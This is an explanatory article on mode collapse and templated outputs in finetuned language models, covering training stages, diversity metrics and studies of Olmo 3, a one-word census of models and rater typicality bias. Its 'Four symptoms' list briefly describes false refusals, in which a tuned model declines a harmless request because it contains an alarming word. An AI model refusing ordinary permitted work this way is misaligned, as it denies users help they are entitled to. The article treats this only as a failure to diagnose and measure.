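# Mode collapse and templated outputs in finetuned language models: causes in training data and fixes

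## How finetuning shapes what a model says, and how sameness is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents to predict what comes next, and the product of that stage, a base model, can carry on a news story, a recipe or a list of exam questions. To turn it into an assistant they train it further, on a far smaller set of example answers and of judgments about answers. This further training is finetuning. It usually makes the answers better, and it often makes them alike: a tuned model may return to one joke, one opening line or one story plot where the base model had many. Researchers use the term mode collapse for this concentration of a model's probability on a few of the many acceptable answers to a prompt. (The mode of a distribution is its most common value.)

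Mode collapse is easy to overlook because any single answer looks fine. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, makes this point and lists everyday signs: prose that readers recognize as "ChatGPTese", a tendency to push unrhymed verse toward rhyme, and an inability to produce random numbers.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and one early draw can determine how the rest of the answer develops.

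Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. With temperature T, a token whose probability was pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and higher temperatures do the reverse. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead of sampling.

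### The stages of training

A base model asked for the capital of France may respond with the same question about Germany, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this example and describes the training stages that usually follow. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to answer by imitating example answers to example prompts. In preference optimization, people or a scoring model compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers do this either by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers are preferred, or with a direct method such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which skips the reward model. If the judges favor familiar wording, the tuned model will produce more of it. Many recipes end with reinforcement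 learning on checkable rewards, where a program checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests.

The amount of data used at each stage of finetuning has changed a good deal. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard recipe around the time ChatGPT appeared, used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000. Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, used about a million examples, about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts with checkable rewards. The usual order is SFT, then preferences, then checkable rewards, but real pipelines return to earlier stages. DeepSeek R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, put large-scale reinforcement learning near the start and then went back to SFT on about 800,000 samples, most of them drawn from the model itself. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists and then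 teaching one student model from all of them. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Pipelines also use output from other developers' models. Tülu 3's examples came mainly from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so a phrase those models overuse can enter the new model's training data as a correct answer.

### What the SFT loss does to answer frequencies

Training needs a number to reduce, the loss. For SFT it is the negative log-probability of the example answer. If x is the prompt, y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the example answer and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, then

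L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the sum.

Suppose a fraction q of the example answers opens with "Certainly!" and the prompts don't help predict which ones do. If the model gives this opening probability p, its average loss on the choice of opening is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = q. A model that fits the data therefore reproduces its frequencies. If 60% of training answers open with "Certainly!", the model will open with it 60% of the time at temperature 1.

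Users often sample at lower temperatures, and there the habit grows. If the remaining 40% of answers share a single rival opening, temperature 0.5 gives the favorite 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%. If four rivals have 10% each, the same setting lifts the favorite to 90%. Under greedy decoding the favorite appears every time, so a modest majority in the training set has become a universal tic. (The sum applies to the first token at which the openings diverge.)

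Raising the temperature adds only limited variety. At temperature 2, the 60/40 split still gives the favorite 55%. If training has pushed an opening to 99%, temperature 2 lowers it only to 91%, and it also makes mistaken tokens more likely at every later step. These small gains explain why *Generative AI mode collapse* calls temperature useless for collapsed models, though that is an overstatement.

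A second problem is that most SFT sets contain one example answer per prompt. That answer carries no information about other good answers, and the loss penalizes them all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "I like coffee". Training on it raises the probability of "coffee" and lowers that of "tea" along with every absurd alternative. They also calculate the size of these changes. If four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the one in the example, a single training step raises its logit in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The alternative that was most probable under the base model is therefore lowered the most. The loss for that example keeps pushing the token's probability up toward 1. This is less of a problem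 in pretraining, because the data are vast. SFT data are limited in size and coverage, and a model that passes over them often enough can begin to memorize them.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, finetuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a popular set of instructions with demonstrations. They scored repeated answers to the same prompt with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the answers share more words and phrases. On a set of short constrained prompts, the score rose for all six models, from 12.7 to 44.5 for Mistral-12B. On story continuations, it rose for five of the six. The exception, Qwen-3-8B, had already been finetuned by its developer and started from a high score. Developers accept this loss of variety in exchange for better quality. Quality grades from another language model rose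 in nearly every case, from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5 for Mistral's stories.

The same experiment gives some evidence that the loss itself contributes to the sameness. Klypa and Cherednichenko kept the data but replaced the standard loss with one that gives more weight to rarely predicted tokens and guards against overconfidence. Mistral's overlap on the short prompts fell from 44.5 to 21.2, and its quality fell from 4.2 to 4.0.

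### Chat template, end token and loss mask

A chat template is the fixed layout that converts a conversation, with its turns and speakers, into the single string of tokens the model receives. In a common version, each turn consists of a special opening marker, the role ("system" for standing instructions, "user" or "assistant"), the message, and a closing marker. The string ends with the opening of an assistant turn, which cues the model to write the answer. Different model families use different markers, and every finetuning stage depends on the layout.

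The end token is the special symbol a model produces to end its answer. In the layout just described, it is the marker that closes a turn. The software that runs the model stops generating when this symbol appears, so the model and the software must use the same one. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used finetuning tool, users of certain base models should set the end token by hand to match the template, so that answers end correctly.

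The loss mask determines which tokens of a training example count in the loss. Usually only the answer counts, because the model is meant to answer questions, not predict them. The mask also excludes padding, the filler added to make the examples in a batch equally long. For conversations with several turns, developers choose whether to train on every assistant turn or only the last. Hugging Face's tool masks prompts by default when the data is split into prompts and completions, but when the data consists of whole conversations, the user has to turn on a separate option to train only on the assistant's turns. An error in the end token or the mask can produce a model that does not stop or that learns to write the wrong text.

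### Four symptoms

Complaints about tuned models tend to run together several faults with different causes. The first thing to establish is which of them is present.

- *The same answer to one prompt.* Someone asks for a joke twenty times and gets the same joke. This is mode collapse in the strict sense.
- *The same template across prompts.* Answers to unrelated questions share an opening, a structure or a stock phrase. The content may differ entirely.
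- *Answers that are too short.* The model replies in a sentence where the question called for a page.
- *False refusals.* The model declines a harmless request, for instance because it contains an alarming word.

Kirk and Mediratta measure the first two separately. Per-input diversity compares several answers to a single prompt, and cross-input diversity compares answers to different prompts. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might tell twenty different jokes but begin each with "Sure, here's a good one!" Kirk (2023), which introduced these measurements to finetuning research, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced output diversity significantly compared with SFT but generalized better to new kinds of input.

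Short answers and false refusals need their own tests. A model could refuse a harmless question in twenty different wordings and still score well on diversity. Counting tokens detects short answers, and a set of harmless requests that look suspicious detects false refusals.

Mode collapse is also different from model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated text degrade as rarer kinds of text gradually disappear.

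### Measuring variety

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a set of options. For options with probabilities pᵢ, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that chooses evenly among eight answers has 3 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally likely options. One can compute entropy over the next token or over whole answers, and the results may differ, because a model can vary its synonyms at every step and still make the same point each time. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* draws this distinction and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

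Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so researchers need measures that tolerate small differences. The simplest counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. Longer texts repeat more n-grams, so many studies use an expectation-adjusted version, which compares the number of different n-grams with the number that random drawing would produce. Both versions measure only wording. "The ocean is calm" and "The sea is still" mean the same thing, but their six two-word runs are all different, so they get a perfect score of 1.

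Researchers use embeddings to compare the meanings of answers. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between all pairs of answers, commonly measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A score near 0 means the answers have nearly the same meaning.

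Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a different measure from ecology, where the diversity of a forest can be stated as an effective number of species. The calculation starts from the similarity of every pair of answers, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). These go into an n-by-n table K for n answers. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues λᵢ gives numbers that add up to one, and if the answers fall into cleanly separate groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

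VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It equals 1 when all answers are identical and n when no two have anything in common. For ten answers to a request for a joke, the two embedding-based measures give these results.

| Ten answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| One joke ten times | 0 | 1 |
| One joke nine times, another once | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Two unrelated jokes, five times each | 0.56 | 2 |
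| Two jokes with similarity 0.5, five times each | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| Ten unrelated jokes | 1 | 10 |

In the nine-to-one case, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and their entropy is 0.325, so the Vendi score is exp(0.325), or about 1.4. The sample contains two jokes, but the second is so rare that it adds only about 0.4 to the score. Friedman and Dieng point out that the average distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a hundred answers are spread evenly over ten unrelated jokes, the average distance is 0.91. With twenty jokes it rises only to 0.96, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

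*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 measures could correctly rank datasets whose order of diversity was known in advance. The datasets varied in the number of categories, the evenness of the spread across them or the distance between them, one at a time. Mean pairwise distance, the most common measure in the literature, did worse than several alternatives on all three, and the paper advises against it. On real sentences, the best single measure was Graph Entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. The test used collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the ranking may not carry over in detail to sixteen replies to one prompt. Results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak with one model and reasonable with another, and an embedding trained to capture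 style could not detect differences in meaning.

Measures of wording and of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model. Between the base model and the finished versions, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, yet the adjusted n-gram score held steady or rose. For one version's stories, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which on its own would suggest that finetuning had made them more varied, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

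Diversity scores don't measure whether the answers are good, so random text would score very well. One of the losses that Klypa and Cherednichenko tested cut Mistral's overlap on the short prompts to 2.9, far below the base model's, but the quality grade fell to 2.0 out of 5.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Most of these difficulties disappear when the answer is a single word, because two answers either match or do not. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used one-word answers to measure how common sameness is among current models. It gave 96 prompts to 105 models from more than twenty developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All but one of the prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and the other asked for any word at all. Each model received each prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation with no system prompt and a requested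 temperature of 1. This produced 78,348 valid answers.

When asked for a tree, the models output "oak" 95% of the time. "Hammer" made up 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of replies, and in the median category the top answer accounted for 58%. Replies varied more in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", accounted for only 23%. When the models could choose any English word, 372 of 816 replies (46%) were "serendipity", and the next most frequent word, "apple", appeared 44 times.

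Several checks count against simple explanations. The 87 models from major developers are slightly more concentrated than the full set, so small or obscure models do not drive the pattern. Word frequency alone does not explain it either. Parikh observed an average share of 63% for the top answer, compared with the 12% expected if the same answers were sampled in proportion to their frequency in English. Dropping the one-word instruction left "oak" at 95%. Asking for something unusual mostly led to a different common answer. When an earlier panel of 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

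People also tend to name the same typical trees, so Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories of the census with published norms that record the first example people think of. The top answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among people, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people named an oak first. The comparison is loose because the human participants were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, and each person counted once while each model counted eight times. When each model also counted once, the effective number of answers in the 14 categories with full human data was still only 2.2 for models, compared with 8.9 for people.

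Parikh measured how unusual each model's answers were by surprisal, the average of −log₂ of the probability of its answers among all the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers were half as common. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Phi-4 the highest, 5.30. Some of the apparent originality comes only from wide sampling. When Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, so its most likely answers were as conventional as any other model's. Only 58 of the 105 services obeyed the temperature setting, so the rerun is of little use for the others. One-word answers also can't be used to measure tone, structure or length, and a model that names varied fruit may still open every email in the same way.

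The census also covered a few open models whose developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each training stage. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the average entropy per category was 3.19 bits in the base model, 1.35 after SFT, 1.15 after DPO and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. This is equivalent to going from about nine equally likely answers to about two, with most of the drop at SFT. When asked to pick a word 199 times, the base model never produced "serendipity"; after SFT it was the most frequent choice, at 14%. Part of the drop in entropy reflects the base model learning to answer at all, so Parikh also compared the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to the panel's most popular answers. The base model already ranked the panel's favorite first in 68% of the categories. SFT didn't change that figure, but it increased the favorite's share of the probability.

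## From text-davinci-002 to Olmo 3: finding the training stage where variety is lost

In 2022 OpenAI gave outside developers access to davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model was far more predictable. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, collected examples of the tuned model's fixed answers and attributed them to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The examples were real, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model.

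### Fixed answers in text-davinci-002

Even at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply to "Are bugs real?" every time, which was that there is no one answer and people must decide for themselves. "Are AIs real?" led to the same template. Many tokens in these replies had a probability above 99%. To test the template, janus rewrote parts of a reply and let the model continue. One edit inserted the claim that people who believe in bugs take mere shadows for substance. The continuation followed from this claim but ended with exactly the same closing sentence as before. The ending changed only after several more edits.

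Random numbers gave a cleaner test because the right distribution is known. For an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Depending on the prompt, text-davinci-002 put roughly 10% to 70% on a single number, usually 97, 33 or 42. If the prompt attributed the number to a fair die, the highest number became the most likely. text-davinci-002 could still produce a fairly even spread when the prompt imitated a Python session, but this worked much less well when the same code appeared inside a chat.

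Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 the replies about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they followed the template briefly before breaking down into nonsense.

At first janus suspected a narrow cause, such as training examples that taught the model to treat controversial questions even-handedly. But the outputs also lacked variety when the prompt was the start of a joke story, in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. In continuation after continuation, the narrator left. OpenAI's finetuning data was unlikely to contain many such stories, so the problem seemed to have spread beyond the kinds of text used in finetuning.

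RLHF looked like a good explanation. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finding answers that score well and doesn't reward it for keeping the others. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, also described a precedent, a model that the company had accidentally trained too hard to write positive text and whose stories all ended at a wedding party. Nearly everyone believed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. For months janus discussed the model's odd behavior with dozens of people on that assumption, and nobody objected.

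Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports that OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised finetuning (SFT) on demonstrations written by people and on highly rated model outputs. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. After learning that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF, janus added a correction and took RLHF out of the essay's title. RLHF could still have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly if some of the highly rated outputs came from models trained with it, since SFT could have copied those models' habits.

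### The entropy comparison of 2023

In 2023 Conjecture published a follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with their actual base model, code-davinci-002, after readers pointed out that the first version had wrongly used davinci. The comparison measured the entropy of the next token after four prompts that called for a random number. The fixation on 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, and the base model did not consistently have more entropy than the tuned ones. The lawyer story was also weaker evidence than it had seemed, because on davinci, at a temperature of 0.3, somebody left in six of ten continuations and three others got stuck repeating themselves.

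The follow-up suggests that RLHF might reduce variety less than SFT because it usually includes a KL penalty, which ordinary SFT lacks. This penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from.

This evidence is thin, though. OpenAI's service reported probabilities only for the top tokens, so the entropy estimates had wide margins of uncertainty, and they covered only four prompts. A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments, that next-token entropy can stay high even if every story ends at the same wedding. The same reader found text-davinci-003 much worse than text-davinci-002 at writing varied poems. The follow-up's author had tried comparing whole answers with embeddings but gave up when similar completions had embeddings that were far apart. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published soon afterwards, included a case where RLHF did lower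 entropy.

The dispute was about models whose training only OpenAI could inspect. To tell which training stage produced a tuned model's behavior, researchers need checkpoints from before and after each stage, and they need to know what data was used. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* made such a stage-by-stage comparison in 2024. Olmo 3 allows a more detailed one because its developers publish the training data along with the checkpoints.

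### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. One is the base model, and the other twelve descend from it.

- *Think* (three checkpoints) writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs came next, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with checkable rewards.
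- *Instruct* (three checkpoints) answers directly. It went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from more sources, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- *RL-Zero* (six models) skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

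The fifteen test tasks included summaries, programs, math problems, stories and questions about contested values. Most had 500 prompts. Each model answered each prompt sixteen times at temperature 0.6, and the researchers scored only Think's final answers, without its written reasoning. They measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance between the sixteen answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

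| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1, but using the lower setting had little effect on the comparison. The base model's average distance was 0.32 at the lower setting and 0.37 at the recommended settings, a difference much smaller than the drop at Think's SFT stage.

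Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast between Think and Instruct to the examples. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 come from related lines of training and write similar answers, and Think learned to imitate them. Instruct's examples had more authors, so its SFT checkpoint kept more variety. That in turn left more for DPO to remove. When Think reached DPO, the preferred and the rejected answers were both close to what it already produced, so there was little left to push apart. (Preference training has its own tendency to narrow, but how much it narrows depends on the model it starts with.)

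The losses behind these averages vary a lot between tasks. Think lost 80% of the base model's variety at SFT on one-sentence news summaries, but only 45% on IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. Instruct lost 9% at SFT and then 63% at DPO on CRUXEval, which asks what a piece of code will output. On the school math problems of GSM8K, DPO increased Instruct's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37.

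RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%, probably because requiring code to pass a test leaves fewer acceptable answers. But the RL-Zero models aren't a substitute for the finished assistants, Think and Instruct. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. When another language model judged stories, the RL-Zero models won about half of their comparisons with the base model, while Think and Instruct won 97%.

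### Wording, meaning and written reasoning

Varied wording can hide this loss, and not only in stories. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, the adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the finished Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. A user who asks for several views on a disputed question may therefore get one view in several phrasings. On GSM8K, however, Think's n-gram score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.32.

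Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether answers logically agree, using a model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. A score of 0 means the answers imply one another, 1 means they are neutral, and anything higher means they contradict each other on balance. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. So Think's answers still conflicted slightly, despite their similar embeddings. That could be remaining real disagreement or simple inconsistency, and we can't tell which from the score.

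Another possible cause was the format, since writing out its reasoning might lead Think to the same conclusion each time. To test this, the researchers started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. They report that variety did not recover on any task, but their scores show it rising by 80% or more on all three summarization tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, it went from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse. A judge model preferred Think's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning, but only 50% of the time without it.

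The conclusion holds for the other twelve tasks. Their average distance was 0.118 with or without reasoning, though turning reasoning off lowered accuracy by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The narrowing is therefore in the model's weights, and switching a reasoning model to direct answers is a poor way to get variety.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

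Some loss of variety is welcome. If a base model gives eight wrong answers to a math problem and a tuned model gives none, the tuned model's answers will be more alike. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of good alternatives. They marked each of the sixteen answers as right or wrong, then computed the average distance among all the answers and among only the right ones. If training had only removed mistakes, the average distance among the right answers would not change.

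On GSM8K, the distance across all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so most of the drop remains when wrong answers are excluded. The study estimates that real narrowing, rather than the removal of wrong answers, accounts for 57–64% of the loss in variety for math, 83% for IFEval, 38% for the programming set MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval.

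These percentages are rough because they depend on how they are calculated. The study's average scores for the finished Think model imply about 70% for GSM8K and 65% for MBPP. The comparison may also mix different problems, because a base model that solves fewer problems gets right answers mainly on the easier ones. Embeddings made for prose can also miss differences in code. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead, variety clearly narrowed, with the distance falling from 0.93 to 0.59.

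The loss of variety has a practical drawback even when the answers are right, because it reduces the gain from voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. Voting over sixteen samples raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points, to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On the algebra problems of the MATH set, the RL-Zero model for mathematics and Think without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first try. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero, whose right answers were twice as varied, and 7 for Think. On TruthfulQA, where the questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

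This method can't separate good losses of variety from bad ones in stories or contested questions, because they have no correct answer to check against. The judges clearly preferred the tuned models' stories, but sixteen of those stories were equivalent to only 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

### How far the two-teacher explanation goes

Instruct's SFT stage began from the Think SFT checkpoint, not directly from the base model as the stage table suggests. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. With the base model at 100, variety fell to 38 after Think SFT, rose to 62 after Instruct SFT, then fell to 39 after DPO and 34 at the end of training. The table's "−38" for Instruct SFT is the change from the base model. Compared with the checkpoint it started from, Instruct SFT gained 24 points.

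A second round of SFT restored more than a third of the variety the first had removed, so SFT doesn't always narrow a model, and the data must matter. But it's hard to tell which property of the data was responsible. Besides having more authors, Instruct's examples left out the reasoning and included calls to software tools. The GPT models among its sources also all come from one company. Instruct's DPO data was different too, with conversations of several turns and pairs judged by a GPT model, so the model's larger loss at that stage may not be entirely due to the variety it still had.

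The explanation doesn't fit every task either. After SFT, Instruct was less varied than Think on IFEval and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. On PRISM, where a wider range of authors should help most, both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when variety disappears more than how much remains at the end. Their advice to draw examples from several models is sensible, but a proper test, which they leave to future work, would mean finetuning the same base model on the same prompts and changing only the number of teachers.

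### Preferences already present in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness back further, to pretraining. They first sampled fifty answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. After SFT, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, and the later stages raised it only modestly. The requests with the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly the same as those after DPO and reinforcement learning.

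That result could mean that SFT creates the sameness or that it brings out sameness already in the base model. To test this, Fortier and colleagues finetuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". The metaphors avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any image that might influence the results. For four of the five topics, one image was still clearly the most common in the finetuned model's outputs. The model could only have learned these associations in pretraining.

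Next they added one metaphor for each test topic to the training set and measured how often its image came back in 100 new metaphors. The result depended on how common the image already was:

- If it was already the model's most frequent image for the topic, it appeared in 48–92% of the new metaphors.
- If it was the sixth most frequent, it appeared in 1–12%.
- If it was an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up. Even with the sandwich in its training data, the model still wrote that time is a river 48% of the time.

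Base models also converged, without any finetuning, when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help." Llama's metaphors for time ranged from rubber bands to worms with a plain prompt, but 87% were rivers with this opening. Olmo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. The opening alone produced much of the narrowing that people usually attribute to finetuning. Chat templates, which mark a reply as an assistant's, can narrow answers in a similar way. Metaphors for other topics converged less. For nostalgia, no image made up more than 31% of any model's metaphors.

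Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their last experiment doesn't support the claim that SFT can't introduce a preference, because the model learned the implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Seven copies are less than 1% of the roughly one thousand examples. A real SFT set may contain a stock phrase thousands of times, so it could easily teach a model something the base model would rarely have written. The injection tests also used only five topics and one base model.

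Still, the base-model explanation and the Olmo 3 results fit together fairly well. Pretraining seems to determine which answer is likely to be the most common, and finetuning strongly affects how often the model gives it. In Parikh's one-word census, too, SFT mostly added probability to answers that the base model already ranked first. The two studies disagree more about the remedy. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse SFT data would help much, but the 24 points that Instruct regained in its second round of SFT are evidence that it can.

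### Default collapse and lost steerability

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse from steerability loss. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. Steerability loss means that the model no longer reliably adopts a perspective when instructed to. A model with a very narrow default can still be easy to steer, so repeating one view doesn't necessarily mean it has lost the ability to express others.

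Their experiment changes the direction of the training data while keeping the method fixed, which the Olmo 3 comparison could not do. The questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each at one end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. For each model, the researchers trained a separate copy toward each end of six scales, which makes twelve runs. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They reserved all questions about work and family for testing.

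Default collapse occurred in both directions on all six scales, even where the base model had leaned the other way. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This held in areas reserved for testing, and the bias carried over to free-form answers, although training used only multiple-choice questions. So one-sided data can reverse a preference, at least between two plausible options. DPO and RLHF had the same effect, which is another reason not to blame a single method.

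Steerability was high at first and declined as training continued. It also fell when DPO or RLHF ran with a weaker KL penalty. In the end, the models often chose the trained side whichever side the prompt asked for. Their ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer but eventually declined too.

To find out why, Dierking and colleagues gave the models the simpler task of reading a description of a perspective and saying which of the two options matches it. Performance on this recognition task fell at about the same rate as steerability. In most failures, then, the model could no longer tell which option the instruction called for. In fewer cases, it could tell but still chose the trained side.

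Brief finetuning on recognition questions alone restored both abilities in Llama-3.1 checkpoints where they had dropped to nearly zero. Both rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Some of the improvement may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other perspective hard to elicit without erasing it.

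Recognition training leaves the narrow default itself alone. For cases where the default should be broader, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a target to the RLHF objective. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and the model pays a penalty for departing from that mix. If ordinary RLHF would give perspective s a share p(s) and the target share is q(s), the best compromise is proportional to

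p(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose RLHF alone would produce a 99-to-1 split and the target is 50-to-50. With α = 0.5 the result is 91 to 9, and with α = 0.8 it is 71 to 29. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of the answers stay as RLHF would have set them. In practice a second language model has to rate the stance of each sampled answer, and the researchers compare the target with the mix over many prompts rather than for each prompt separately. A model could therefore meet the target and still give the same answer every time to any particular question. So far they have tried the method in only two settings. In both, the mix of views on one scale moved closer to its target while the model learned the rewarded view on another.

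## The repeated coffee joke: preference data that favors the familiar

In a demonstration on the project page for *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which come from three competing companies, all gave exactly the same joke about coffee. In another example, a single model responded to five requests for a joke about cars with the same joke each time, about a car that got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road.

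Zhang and colleagues attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process. Raters with these habits would push a model toward answers that were already likely before tuning, which fits the evidence that tuned models mostly concentrate on such answers.

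### Testing whether raters prefer likely text

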